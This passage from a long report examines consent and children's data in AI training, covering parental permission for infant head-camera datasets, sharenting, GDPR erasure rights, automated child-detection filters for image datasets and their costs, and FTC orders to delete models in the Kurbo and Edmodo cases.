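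More such uses are likely. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes another model trained on SAYCam and a plan to add BabyView. A further competition is due to start officially at NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026).

### Permission without benefit

When one person makes a decision on another's behalf, ethicists call it proxy consent. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in its 1995 statement *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice*, preferred to say that parents give permission, because strictly a person can consent only for themselves. US federal research rules also use the term "permission". The distinction matters here because a parent's permission does not settle what the child would have wanted.

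Parents normally decide for young children because they know them best and want them to do well. That reasoning supports a parent's consent to a vaccination, which benefits the child. Child S got no comparable benefit from the recordings, and neither would Nora.

The theologian Paul Ramsey argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that parents have no authority to volunteer a child for research that does not benefit the child, because taking part is a gift that only the participant can make. Richard McCormick replied in *Proxy Consent in the Experimentation Situation* (1974) that everyone ought to do a little for other people when it is almost no burden. He concluded that parents may presume a child would agree to research that carries only slight risk, because the child ought to agree.

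McCormick's argument fits SAYCam fairly well, because learning how babies acquire words is a common good and wearing a headband camera for a few hours a week is a small burden. The argument applies poorly to commercial training, even if the risk to the child is equally small, because a two-year-old does not seem to owe a contribution to a company's next product.

The usual alternative is to ask what is best for the child. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in actions concerning children, which leaves room for other considerations. A parent or doctor who applies the standard more strictly must choose whatever is best for the particular child, which would rule out almost all research without a direct benefit. Brazil's regulator faced the same difficulty when it asked Meta how AI training served children.

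HomeBank's *Consent for Use of Data*, a form for families who make home audio recordings, states that sharing reduces the privacy of the people recorded and makes it more likely that the public will benefit. Describing that exchange as in the child's best interests would be dishonest. US research rules don't require that claim, because they allow a study with no direct benefit to the child if the risk is minimal, meaning roughly what a child meets in ordinary life.

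Wearing the camera probably meets that test. The archive is harder to judge because it gives hundreds of institutions the right to request video of a child being changed, which is not usually part of ordinary life.

### What a toddler can refuse

Assent is the child's own agreement, which researchers seek in addition to the parent's permission. Under the US rules, this agreement must be affirmative, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The rules let an ethics board drop the requirement when children are too young to be consulted, as a seven-month-old is.

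A two-year-old is a less clear case because she can pull a camera off her head, even though she can't understand what a video library is. Sullivan and colleagues report that when a child persistently refused to wear the camera, the adults put it nearby and continued recording from there.

This is defensible if the child was objecting to the headband, as most toddlers would, because that objection isn't a view on data sharing. But refusing is the only decision about the research that a child of that age can make, and stopping for the day would have delayed the work very little. Researchers could end a session when a child keeps refusing, without claiming that the child understood the consent form.

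Databrary expects older children to agree for themselves, as well as their parents. Its template includes a script the researcher reads aloud to tell the child that she can keep her recordings out of the library even if her parents say yes. The recordings can be shared only if she clearly agrees, so if a shy nine-year-old just shrugs, hers stay out, as they should.

### Evolving capacities and an open future

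Under Article 5 of the UN Convention, parents guide a child in exercising her rights "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Under Article 12, children who can form a view may express it, and adults must give it weight according to the child's age and maturity. On this approach, authority moves gradually from parent to child. A ten-year-old may be able to decide whether her mother posts a picture of her but not be able to judge a contract with a software company.

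The UN committee that monitors the Convention applied this to technology in its General Comment No. 25 (2021). If a company or researcher relies on consent, the committee wants it to come from the child or the parent, depending on the child's age and evolving capacity, before any processing starts. It also wants children to be able to withdraw consent later. The comment is authoritative guidance, not a treaty. Australia is a party to the Convention, but the United States has never ratified it, so neither document binds American researchers.

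SAYCam and BabyView meet this standard well at first, when the children have hardly any capacity, but poorly afterwards. Their published procedures don't include asking the children what they think when they are older, at ten or fifteen for example, so the parents' decision continues to apply.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained what might be wrong with that in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A small child cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for the child until she is old enough. Someone can violate such a right while she is still small, by removing the choice before she can make it. One of Feinberg's main examples was the Amish, a religious community that had won the right to take its children out of school after eighth grade. He worried that a child educated only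 for farm life could not later choose to become an engineer.

The right to decide whether strangers may watch recordings of one's infancy is a good candidate for a right-in-trust. An adult can keep such recordings private or publish them, but a child whose parents have shared them with hundreds of institutions will never be able to keep them fully private.

Training less obviously limits the child's future choices. Child S can still take up any career he likes after a model has learned the word "ball" from his toys. The SAYCam recordings reveal much more than the model does, since they show nursing and crying, while the model mostly stores associations between words and pictures. Feinberg's argument therefore counts more heavily against sharing the recordings widely than against training on them. That would change if a model could reproduce a child's face or voice, or if an insurer or employer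 could use a model to infer something about the adult the child becomes.

Feinberg also recognised a limit to his argument. No upbringing leaves every option open, because teaching a child the violin takes time from football. The most a parent can do is avoid closing important options without good reason. The importance of this option will vary between people, which is a reason to let each of them decide when they can.

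### Permission that parents can't take back

Most activities that parents permit, such as a school trip or a drama club, end on their own or can be stopped, but a developer keeps the model it has trained on a child's recordings. If child S's family revoked its permission, Databrary could stop sharing the footage, but people who have downloaded the model would still have it. Removing one child's influence from a trained model is technically difficult, and the family has no control over other people's copies. The family also could not recall the published article on SAYCam, which anyone can read and which includes personal details about the children.

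Parents also can't know what they are permitting. In 2013 even a psychologist could hardly have foreseen a public competition to train vision-language models, run partly by Meta. Brown University's *GUID Data Repository Parent Permission Template* (2023) is unusually direct about this. It warns parents that researchers may use their child's data for purposes they and their child do not intend, including research they disagree with.

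A warning of that kind is honest, but anyone who consents on that basis is agreeing to uses they haven't been told about. European law accepts a version of this. Recital 33 of the GDPR, part of the regulation's explanatory text, allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research because researchers often cannot specify every purpose when they collect data.

A better approach is to tell parents the limits on how the recordings can be used. Parents may be unable to picture the research of 2040, but they can understand a promise that nobody will sell the recordings, try to identify the child or build a model that imitates her voice. Databrary already makes the first two promises. It could add the third and require researchers to ask families again before a new kind of use, such as a company's competition. Asking again costs money and some families will have moved, so a sensible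 rule would cover the recordings but not every statistic drawn from them.

A photograph on a public blog has none of these limits. Nora's mother set no conditions when she posted the birthday picture, and she did not think of posting it as giving permission for anything.

### When the parent posts

The law usually relies on parents to protect a child's privacy from others. In *Sharenting: Children's Privacy in the Age of Social Media* (2017), Stacey Steinberg, a law professor at the University of Florida, pointed out that parents guard their children's personal information but also tell their children's stories online. When these roles conflict, nobody protects the child's privacy from the parent.

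Parents often have good reasons to post about their children. The mother who asked a forum about Nora's seizures needed help, and other families may have learned from the answers. Steinberg accepts that parents have a right to talk about their own lives, one that is strongly protected in the United States. She wants to inform parents rather than punish them, much as doctors warned parents about smoking near children. Her suggestions include letting children veto posts about themselves once they are old enough to understand, and considering how they will feel when they find the posts later.

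General Comment 25 makes the same point when it lists parents who share photographs online among the possible threats to a child's privacy.

Research families can have conflicts of interest too. A psychologist may gain professionally from recordings of her own child, and 7 of BabyView's 31 families were those of cognitive development researchers. It would be unfair to assume that this swayed any of them, and an ethics board reviewed both projects, which doesn't happen when a parent blogs about a child.

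Courts can sometimes help when the adults disagree. In 2020 a court in the Dutch province of Gelderland ordered a grandmother to take pictures of her grandchildren off Facebook and Pinterest because their mother had not agreed to them. The court could act because the mother objected, and there would have been no case if she had posted the pictures herself.

A French law of February 2024 makes both parents jointly responsible for protecting their child's image and requires them to involve the child according to her age and maturity. If they disagree, a judge can forbid one parent to publish pictures without the other's agreement. This brings the child's evolving capacities into family law, but a six-year-old seems unlikely to enforce the requirement against two parents who both want to post pictures.

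### The case for leaving it to parents

Parents already make lifelong decisions for their children, such as their name, first language, religion and country, and no one asks the child at 18 whether to reverse them. Being included in a training set is trivial compared with moving to another continent. A state that supervised every family photograph would also intrude on privacy far more than most of the photographs do.

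This is a strong argument against forbidding parents to decide, but it doesn't show that a parent's decision should bind the child for good. Nobody can change a child's first language when she turns 18, but an archive can stop sharing her videos and a website can take down her picture. Some parental choices are unavoidably permanent, but that is a poor reason to make others permanent for convenience. The purpose also differs, since parents usually choose a school or a country with the child's own life in mind.

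The other argument is that if developers left out every child, their systems would work less well for children as a group, as speech recognition trained mainly on adults already does. A smart speaker's mistakes only frustrate a toddler, but a hospital system trained without data on toddlers could do more harm.

Careful consent doesn't ensure that the children recorded are representative. In 24 of BabyView's 31 families, at least one parent had a graduate degree. The families described none of the children as Black, although about 42 per cent of the children were multiracial. People with time, money and trust in universities volunteer more readily, and a model built only on their recordings might work better for their children than for others.

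The argument supports collecting some children's data for purposes that help children, which volunteers can supply if researchers recruit more widely, but it doesn't justify taking every child's data. It is also much weaker for an image generator trained on birthday photographs, because no child is worse off if the generator is bad at drawing five-year-olds.

### How the GDPR divides the decision

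The GDPR's digital consent age, which each country sets between 13 and 16 (14 in Austria, 16 in Germany), is a rough attempt to put children's evolving capacities into law. A fixed age is easy to apply but ignores differences between children. It also treats every service alike, so a 14-year-old in Vienna can consent to a recipe app and a chatbot on the same terms.

The age applies only when an online service relies on consent, so it does not govern a parent's own posts or a university study. When a teenager can agree to a study for herself depends on each country's law and ethics boards.

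The regulation's right to erasure comes closest to Feinberg's idea. Article 17 lets people demand deletion on several grounds, including that a company collected the data in connection with an online service offered to them as children. According to Recital 65, the right matters particularly for someone who consented as a child without fully understanding the risks, and she keeps it after she grows up.

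The right to have data deleted has exceptions. A company can keep data it needs for freedom of expression, and researchers can refuse if deletion would probably make their work impossible or seriously impair it. Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. A university might argue that removing one child would spoil a 31-family study. That would be true if the study were about how that child learned to talk, but the argument would be less convincing for a competition with 863 hours of video.

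### Nora at 2, 10, 14 and 18

Suppose Nora's family lives in Vienna. When she is two, her parents join a university project on the same terms as BabyView, and her mother also keeps the public blog.

When Nora is two, her parents decide everything for her. An ethics board has reviewed the project, but no one has reviewed the blog. Nora can pull the camera off, and careful researchers will then end the session. Her parents have six months after each recording to withdraw it before anyone else sees it. After that, they can ask Databrary to stop sharing it, and they can take down the blog at any time, but neither step removes the copies other people already have.

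If the university wants to film Nora again when she is ten, it should ask her as well as her parents, and accept her decision if she refuses. Nobody has to ask her about the old recordings. If a language-learning app wants to rely on consent to keep her voice and train a speech model with it, her parents must give that consent. Suppose Nora also finds the blog and hates the picture with the cake. She has the right to erasure at any age, and the Irish regulator's view is that children can exercise their own data protection rights when they have the capacity and it is in their interests. In practice, a ten-year-old who wants a picture removed will ask her mother, even though the complaint is about her mother.

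At 14, Nora can decide about the app herself, though in Germany she would have to wait until she was 16. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent, she can confirm, change or withdraw what her parents agreed to, and the company must tell her this. If she does nothing, their consent stays valid. This default benefits the company, since few teenagers will read a message about a speech model. If she withdraws consent, the company has to stop using her recordings for training and normally has to delete them if she asks. The digital consent age gives her no new power over the head-camera videos, even though at 14, an age Child S has also reached, she is old enough to be embarrassed by them.

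At 18, her parents' authority ends and she makes all the decisions. She can ask the app to erase anything it still has from her childhood. If a platform or developer holds the blog pictures, she can object, and it would have to show compelling reasons to keep using them. Her mother may be able to rely on the exemption for household activities, so the two of them might have to settle her mother's own use of the pictures by talking about it.

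The videos will be the hardest to deal with. Databrary says that US federal policy does not require researchers to ask participants again when they come of age, if that is impractical or would add to the risk. This makes some sense, because asking Nora at 18 means keeping a record for sixteen years of which name belongs to which video, and that record could leak. But if researchers don't ask her, she may never hear that the videos exist.

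If she does hear and contacts Databrary, it will send her to the researcher who filmed her, because it doesn't normally know who appears in which video. That researcher may have retired. Databrary's staff can then look after the files, but they will not change who may see them without written instructions from the university. Nora would have to persuade the university, where perhaps nobody remembers the project, to find the recordings and identify her as the two-year-old in them.

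## Filtering children out of a dataset

Nora would have much less to track down at 18 if the people who built the datasets had left her out. To filter children out before training, a developer has to find them among millions or billions of pictures that no person has looked through.

### Two reasons to filter

One reason to filter children out of a dataset is privacy, because a model can't reproduce a picture it was never trained on. The other is to keep image generators from producing sexual abuse images of children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that child-safety groups such as Thorn want developers to keep children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to do this.

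A filter meant to protect privacy should find real, identifiable children. It can ignore cartoons, but it should include a 17-year-old who looks 22, because the law still treats her as a child. A filter meant to keep a generator from producing abuse images should also remove drawings and statues of children, since the generator can learn from those too. For this second filter, how old a person looks matters most.

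Incomplete filtering does more to protect children's privacy than to stop a model from generating abuse images. If a filter removes nine out of ten children's photographs, most of the children gain some privacy, but a generator can still learn what children look like from the photographs that remain. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering gave limited protection against abuse images in models that companies keep on their own servers, and none in models whose weights (the trained parameters) are public.

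### How detectors work

The usual method is to estimate age from faces. A program finds each face in a picture, estimates the person's age, and flags the picture if the youngest person seems to be under 18. It doesn't flag a picture if it finds no face, so a photograph of a child from behind would stay in the dataset. Some newer estimators also use the body, which helps when a face is small or turned away.

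Age-estimation software may fail to identify a child even when the face is clear. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that age estimators trained mostly on adults do poorly on children, and that accuracy drops sharply in adolescence. A program that is wrong by two years will still classify a five-year-old as a child, but it may classify a 17-year-old as an adult.

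A developer can instead use a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, to check whether an image contains a child. The model can use clues from the whole scene, such as a school uniform or a cot, but these sometimes lead to errors. *Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reported a child in a picture of a woman holding two dolls.

Captions are a third source of evidence. Software can search them for words such as "toddler", or a language model can judge whether they suggest a child. A language model should understand "Nora's fifth birthday at Grandma's", even though it contains none of the obvious words. Many captions give no hint. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, found a child in a picture with a caption about athletes racing at a stadium.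 *Large image datasets* (2020) had already reported infants and children in ImageNet, an older collection of labelled pictures, under labels such as "seat belt", "sunscreen" and "screwdriver".

Developers can combine methods by flagging a picture if any method detects a child. This finds more children, but it also wrongly flags more pictures without children.

### The largest comparison so far

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on two sets of hand-labelled images. Kireev and colleagues made the larger set from CC3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images. When they downloaded it in September 2024, about a third of the links failed, which left 2,267,817 images. They used software to select those that seemed to contain a person, including drawings and statues, and took 10,000 of them at random.

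Two of the researchers then went through all 10,000 images. They labelled 1,675 as showing a child and 8,262 as not showing one, and couldn't agree on the other 63. The second set had 2,000 images from LAION-Face, which is made up of images from an earlier LAION dataset in which software had found a human face. Of the 2,000 images, 237 showed a child.

The researchers labelled people by how old they looked, because the rules did not allow them to look anyone up. If a 17-year-old looked like an adult, they labelled her as one, and a detector that did the same was scored as correct. The test therefore probably overstates slightly how well the detectors would work as privacy tools.

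Three measures describe the results:

- The detection rate is the share of pictures with a child that a method flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of pictures without a child that it flags anyway.
- Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really do show a child.

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, combined with a long list of keywords, had the highest detection rate on either set, at 93.9 per cent. In the CC3M set, this method flagged about 1,573 of the 1,675 pictures with a child and missed about 102. It also flagged about 2,892 pictures without a child, or 35 per cent of them. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that did contain a child, was therefore only 35.2 per cent.

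The table shows which method found the most children with each kind of evidence, according to Creţu and colleagues.

| Test set | Evidence and method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption: DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 7.3 |
| CC3M | Image: LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% | 0.16 |
| CC3M | Both: LLaVA and keywords | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% | 0.17 |
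| LAION-Face | Caption: DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% | 7.0 |
| LAION-Face | Image: Amazon Rekognition, a face-based age estimator | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% | 0.52 |
| LAION-Face | Both: Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% | 7.5 |

Rekognition did well on LAION-Face, where nearly every picture has a visible face. On the CC3M pictures from Kireev and colleagues' earlier test, it found only 61 to 64 per cent of the children, depending on how the researchers interpreted its age ranges. Searching CC3M captions for "child" and "children" found 10.6 per cent.

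On CC3M, LLaVA combined with DeepSeek-V3 had a detection rate of 91.7 per cent and a false positive rate of 17.5 per cent. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with a keyword list caught about 37 more pictures of children but wrongly flagged about 1,450 more pictures without any. The list had 556 entries, including affectionate and old-fashioned words, and the software also matched them inside longer words. Because "brat" was on the list, it flagged captions containing "celebration". "Son" was also on the list, so captions containing "person" or "season" would have been flagged too.

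LLaVA and DeepSeek-V3 are now well behind the best models, so a current model would probably miss fewer children. It still couldn't tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old if nothing in the picture or caption showed the difference.

### What it costs to check every picture

Image generators are trained on billions of pictures. Creţu and colleagues calculate that checking the about two billion images in the English part of LAION-5B one at a time would take 10 years at 0.17 seconds per image and 476 years at 7.5 seconds.

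A developer with many graphics processors (GPUs) could finish much sooner, but would need just as much computing. At 0.17 seconds each, two billion images would take roughly 94,000 GPU hours. Creţu and colleagues put training the first Stable Diffusion models at tens of thousands of GPU hours, so checking the images for children could take as much computing as training the generator.

The most effective method was impractical even for the researchers, who had 34.3 million images from LAION-Face. It would have cost about $23,400 in fees to Amazon and DeepSeek and, by their estimate, taken 11,920 days, although 7.5 seconds per image comes to about 3,000 days. They used LLaVA and the keyword list instead, which took eight GPUs nine days. That method found 87.3 per cent of the children in the LAION-Face test, so they estimate that about 519,000 pictures of children stayed in the dataset.

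Caetano and colleagues tried a smaller age-estimation model that used about one-eighteenth as much electricity as their vision-language model, but it found 85.8 per cent of the children, which they considered too few. A sum like $23,400 is a serious obstacle for a university group, but not for a company that sells an image generator.

### Why another test reached 99 per cent

Caetano and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.0 per cent, with a false positive rate of 24.4 per cent. They used a version of LLaVA too, so the higher detection rate is due in large part to their test pictures.

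Caetano and colleagues took their test images from #PraCegoVer, a collection of public Instagram posts with captions in Portuguese. They drew 4,500 posts using keywords related to subjects such as children, family, school and the beach. From these they picked out by hand 701 pictures of identifiable children and 663 pictures of other things, some chosen to confuse the model. Creţu and colleagues argue that the keywords made the test easier. The hand selection probably left out children barely visible in the background, whereas Kireev and colleagues took whatever their random draw produced, including partly visible bodies.

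The two tests also differ in which pictures they count. Caetano and colleagues told their model to ignore cartoons and any child whose face wasn't visible, because they thought such pictures posed little risk to privacy. That definition suits a privacy filter better than one that counts statues. But their filter doesn't read captions, so it could keep a picture of Nora from behind in the dataset with her full name underneath.

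The 99.0 per cent was also the best result from 72 combinations of model, setting and question that the researchers tried on the same 1,364 pictures. Picking the best of many results usually exaggerates performance, but most of the others also scored above 95 per cent. Among the exceptions, the wording of the question could make a large difference. One version of LLaVA found 87.0 per cent of the children when asked only whether there were any in the picture, and 14.7 per cent when told to ignore cartoons and hidden faces.

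The researchers then tested their best-performing combination on 100,000 photographs from Open Images, a large public dataset. The detection rate fell to 71.7 per cent. Some of the apparent mistakes were labelling errors, since many adult women in the dataset were mislabelled as "girls", so the true rate was probably higher. Other mistakes were real failures, which often involved teenagers.

The filter flagged 41,900 of the 272,245 pictures in the cleaned Instagram collection, or 15.4 per cent. The test's false positive rate of 24.4 per cent would have produced over 66,000 flags even if the collection had contained no children. The filter must therefore wrongly flag ordinary Instagram pictures less often than the confusing ones in the test.

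For a developer filtering a web scrape, the 93.9 per cent from the random sample is a better guide than 99.0 or 71.7, although CC3M's captions are tidier than most on the web. Caetano and colleagues did not check whether their filter worked equally well for children of different ethnicities, so it might leave children from some groups in the training data more often than others.

### What happened to CC3M

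Every image in the CC3M test set seemed to include a person, but most images in the full dataset do not. Creţu and colleagues ran LLaVA and the keyword list on all 2,267,817 images, and their figures give a rough idea of what the filter removed.

About 41.9 per cent of the images contain people, and 16.9 per cent of those show a child. That is about 160,600 images of children, or 7 per cent of the dataset. At a detection rate of 93.9 per cent, the filter caught about 150,800 of them and missed about 9,800. The number missed is a minimum, because the software used to detect people may have overlooked some people.

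The filter removed about 617,000 images, or 27.2 per cent of the total. If 150,800 of these showed a child, about 466,000, or roughly three in four, did not. Some 190,000 of those probably showed no person at all, since the false positive rate for pictures of people accounts for only about 276,000. The keyword list is the likely reason these were removed, because a caption such as "autumn season in the mountains" would have been enough to trigger the filter.

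The developer in this example loses about a fifth of the dataset unnecessarily. That loss is substantial for a collection of two million images, but probably tolerable for a company with billions to choose from. The families benefit from the filtering because it removes more than nine in ten of the children's pictures.

A company that trains on its users' posts can find most of the children in them, but not all. No automatic filter could therefore fully satisfy a law that prohibited training on any child's picture. If two billion images contained children in the same proportion as CC3M, this method would leave more than eight million pictures of children in the data. Caetano and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a filtered dataset is free of children.

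### What the models lost

Creţu and colleagues trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of CC3M and LAION-Face and compared the results. A general measure of image quality changed by a statistically significant amount in only two of the comparisons. The filter removed a quarter of the training images, most of them wrongly, but this did little visible harm on average.

The average did not show some changes in subjects that often appear alongside children. The researchers asked each model for 50 pictures each of a "playground", a "mother" and a "woman", and had people rate the results. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter had probably removed most of the playgrounds. CC3M has many pictures without people, and the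 model trained on it could still draw playgrounds after filtering.

Both filtered models drew older mothers. The LAION-Face model also became more likely to produce a painting-like image when asked for a mother or a woman. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings, but did not measure this.

A filter with fewer false positives corrected some of these effects and caused others. The LAION-Face model no longer depicted mothers as significantly older, but the CC3M model became worse at depicting playgrounds. Some distortion is likely even with an accurate filter, because removing images of children also removes the other people and places in them. A larger dataset would leave more images of playgrounds to learn from, but the mothers in it would still mostly be women photographed without their children.

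These are small losses for a general image generator, but children may need some other systems to recognise them. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes a study of the images used to train medical AI. A third of the images had no age information, and only 6,026 of the remaining 512,608 (1.2 per cent) were of children. Lauren Erdman, the study's corresponding author, said that doctors can't assume such tools will work the same way for children.

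### Other ways to keep children out

A developer could blur every face instead of looking for children, which avoids judging anyone's age and keeps the rest of each picture. But CommonPool's blurring missed many faces and left the captions unchanged. Hong and colleagues also note that models trained on the blurred images could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance. The dataset's makers suggest that the models either used other clues in the pictures or learned from faces that the blurring had missed.

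Leaving out whole websites takes less work, because a developer needs only a list of addresses. In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, does not forbid scraping for AI, but describes the risks as more serious for vulnerable people such as minors. LexBlog explains that the guidance requires developers to set precise criteria before collecting data and to filter out what they don't need. The CNIL also generally expects further safeguards, such as excluding sites with particularly intrusive content. It has separate advice about certain kinds of site for developers who can't set precise criteria. The law firm BCLP gives social networks used mainly by minors as an example of such sites.

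Excluding such networks would protect many teenagers, whom age estimators often miss. It would not protect Nora, whose picture is on her mother's blog. Excluding sites made for children would not help much either, judging by the CommonPool audit.

Many website owners have changed their robots.txt files since 2023 to disallow AI crawlers, but CommonPool's web snapshots were taken before then. According to Hong and colleagues, the software that downloads the dataset's images doesn't check a site's current robots.txt file, though it does follow instructions attached to individual images. A preschool that decided in 2024 to block these downloads would therefore have had to mark each image.

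The French guidance also suggests an opt-out register, which it calls a "push-back list". Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, already works with a Spawning AI tool that lets people search the dataset for their information and remove it. Parents can use the tool only if they know about the dataset and have something to search for. If Nora's mother registers the address of her blog, the developer will miss copies of the picture on other sites. A template of Nora's face might find those copies, but the register would then be a database of children's faces, and few parents would want to add their child to it.

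Another option is to buy licences for pictures. A licence normally comes from the copyright owner, often the photographer, and Hong and colleagues point out that this may not be the person in the picture. A licence for Nora's school portrait would respect her privacy only if the seller also had her parents' permission for AI training. A developer can at least demand proof of that permission from a supplier, which it can't do for pictures collected from across the web.

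Inside Privacy lists synthetic data among the measures that can help a developer justify training under the French guidance. Kireev and colleagues mention a collection of 188,000 computer-generated pictures of children's faces. These pictures show no real child directly and might be good enough for training an age estimator. But a program normally has to learn from photographs of real children before it can generate convincing pictures of them, so someone still has to ask where those photographs came from.

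### Finding children means examining everyone

To filter children out of a dataset, a developer has to examine every picture in it. A face-based filter estimates the age of everyone it detects, including adults, and one that uses a commercial service such as Amazon Rekognition sends all the pictures to another company. Estimating someone's age doesn't identify them, so it doesn't automatically involve biometric data under the GDPR, but it still uses personal data.

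A filter also produces a list of pictures of children. Caetano and colleagues warn that somebody could use their method to collect these pictures instead of removing them, with very little programming. A developer can reduce the danger by deleting the list along with the pictures, or by filtering before saving anything. Researchers have a harder choice, because a public benchmark needs labels that others can check. Kireev and colleagues published the web addresses, captions and labels for their test pictures, including those that show children.

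The detectors depend on children's data too. An age estimator needs examples of children to recognise them well, and Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used had learned from data that included children. They do not endorse this practice, and hope for methods that need no children's data. A more practical compromise might be to use a modest set of photographs, with enough teenagers and enough variety to correct the worst errors. Parents would have to agree to let developers keep their children's pictures for the specific purpose of filtering other children out of datasets.

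## Removing a child's data from a trained model

A filter can keep a child's data out of a model only before training starts. After that, a regulator can order the company to destroy the model, or the company can try to remove the data's influence while keeping the rest of the model intact. In 2022, a case over a diet app became the first children's privacy case in which the FTC obtained a model deletion order.

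### The Kurbo order

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed an app, Kurbo by WW, for children as young as eight. Children recorded their food, exercise and weight in the app, which also collected names, email addresses and birth dates.

The FTC alleged that the companies had broken COPPA in several ways. Until late 2019, a child could open an account by claiming to be over 13. Hundreds of users who did so later changed their profiles to show that they were younger, but kept their accounts until FTC staff contacted the companies. Parents who signed up a child saw a privacy notice only if they clicked one of a string of links, and the app did not check that these people were parents. The companies also kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*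 (2022), from the law firm Wiley, adds that they later kept it for three years, even if the child had stopped using the app.

The companies settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022. It required the companies to pay $1.5 million and, within 30 days, to destroy the personal information from every account unless a parent had been notified and had consented. They could keep a child's information for no more than a year after the child last used the app.

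The companies also had 90 days to destroy any "affected work product", which the order defined as any model or algorithm they had built "in whole or in part" with the personal information of children who used Kurbo. Because of the words "in part", if WW had trained a model on data from a million adults and ten of these children, it would have had to destroy the whole model. Read literally, the definition applies whether or not the children's parents had consented, although the FTC's announcement describes the order as covering illegally collected data.

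The companies had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that they had destroyed the affected models.

Kurbo may not have had a model to destroy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the data, and that nobody had identified an affected model. The law firm thought the FTC was penalising a use of the data that might never have happened. But the requirement to destroy models places little burden on a company that has none, and it stops a company from keeping one that investigators missed. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes the aim as preventing companies from benefiting from the data later.

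### Edmodo

The next children's case was against Edmodo, whose online classrooms let teachers share materials and hold discussions with pupils. According to the FTC, Edmodo used pupils' information for advertising without their parents' consent, and told schools that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA. Until at least 2020 it also kept the information indefinitely.

A federal magistrate judge signed the order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* on 27 June 2023. Its definition of affected work product is narrower than the Kurbo order's, because it covers only models developed with information that Edmodo collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation. Both orders include models developed "in whole or in part" with the covered information. Like COPPA, the Edmodo order protects only children under 13, so Edmodo could keep a model trained only on the work of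 14-year-olds.

Edmodo had 60 days to destroy the personal information and 90 days to destroy the models. Its sworn statement had to give the number of accounts for which parents or schools had agreed, refused or not replied. It could keep a model if another law required it to, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to explain why. Once that duty ended, it had 30 days to destroy the model and swear that it had done so.

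To check compliance, the government can also demand further sworn reports and documents at 14 days' notice, question Edmodo's staff, and pose as a customer. Edmodo has to create compliance records for ten years. These powers are considerable, but the order does not require an outside expert to examine the company's systems. For the sworn reports to be reliable, somebody at Edmodo would have to know which data went into which model, and a company that kept poor records could swear in good faith to something untrue.

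The order probably changed little in practice. Edmodo had stopped operating in the United States around September 2022, and the $6 million penalty was suspended because the company could not pay. The order also excluded services Edmodo provided to foreign governments, so it did nothing for pupils in those countries.

Other companies received similar orders that year. Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully viewed, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete face recognition models built from photographs of shoppers. The order against Amazon over Alexa restricted only the future use of recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

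### Since 2025

The FTC does not appear to have obtained another model deletion order since its leadership changed in January 2025. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Meador added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The Disney settlement over children's videos required no deletion of data, and the Justice Department did not mention any when it announced its $400 million settlement with TikTok.

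TikTok still has a duty to delete under a 2019 order against its predecessor, Musical.ly. The order required the company to take down videos made by under-13s and to destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it, according to Constantin (2026) in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*. The new settlement would have ended the order, but a judge rejected the deal in September, MediaPost reported. The duties Constantin lists concern videos and data, and do not mention models.

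The face recognition company Clarifai says it deleted models without being ordered to. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid had given it nearly three million users' photographs without telling the users. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid in March 2026 required no deletion. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai then certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. This was twelve years after it received the photographs, and it did not say how long it had used the models.

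South Korea's data protection commission, the PIPC, has gone further than the FTC in this period. In January 2025 it ordered Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers could afford purchases in Apple's App Store (PIPC, 2025). Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, had supplied its users' information for the model without their consent. Edaily reports that a Seoul court has since ruled against Kakao Pay's challenge to its own sanctions. The case did not concern children, but the PIPC ordered the destruction to deal with the root cause of the violation, and that reasoning would also apply to children's data.

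### Why the remedy suits a small app

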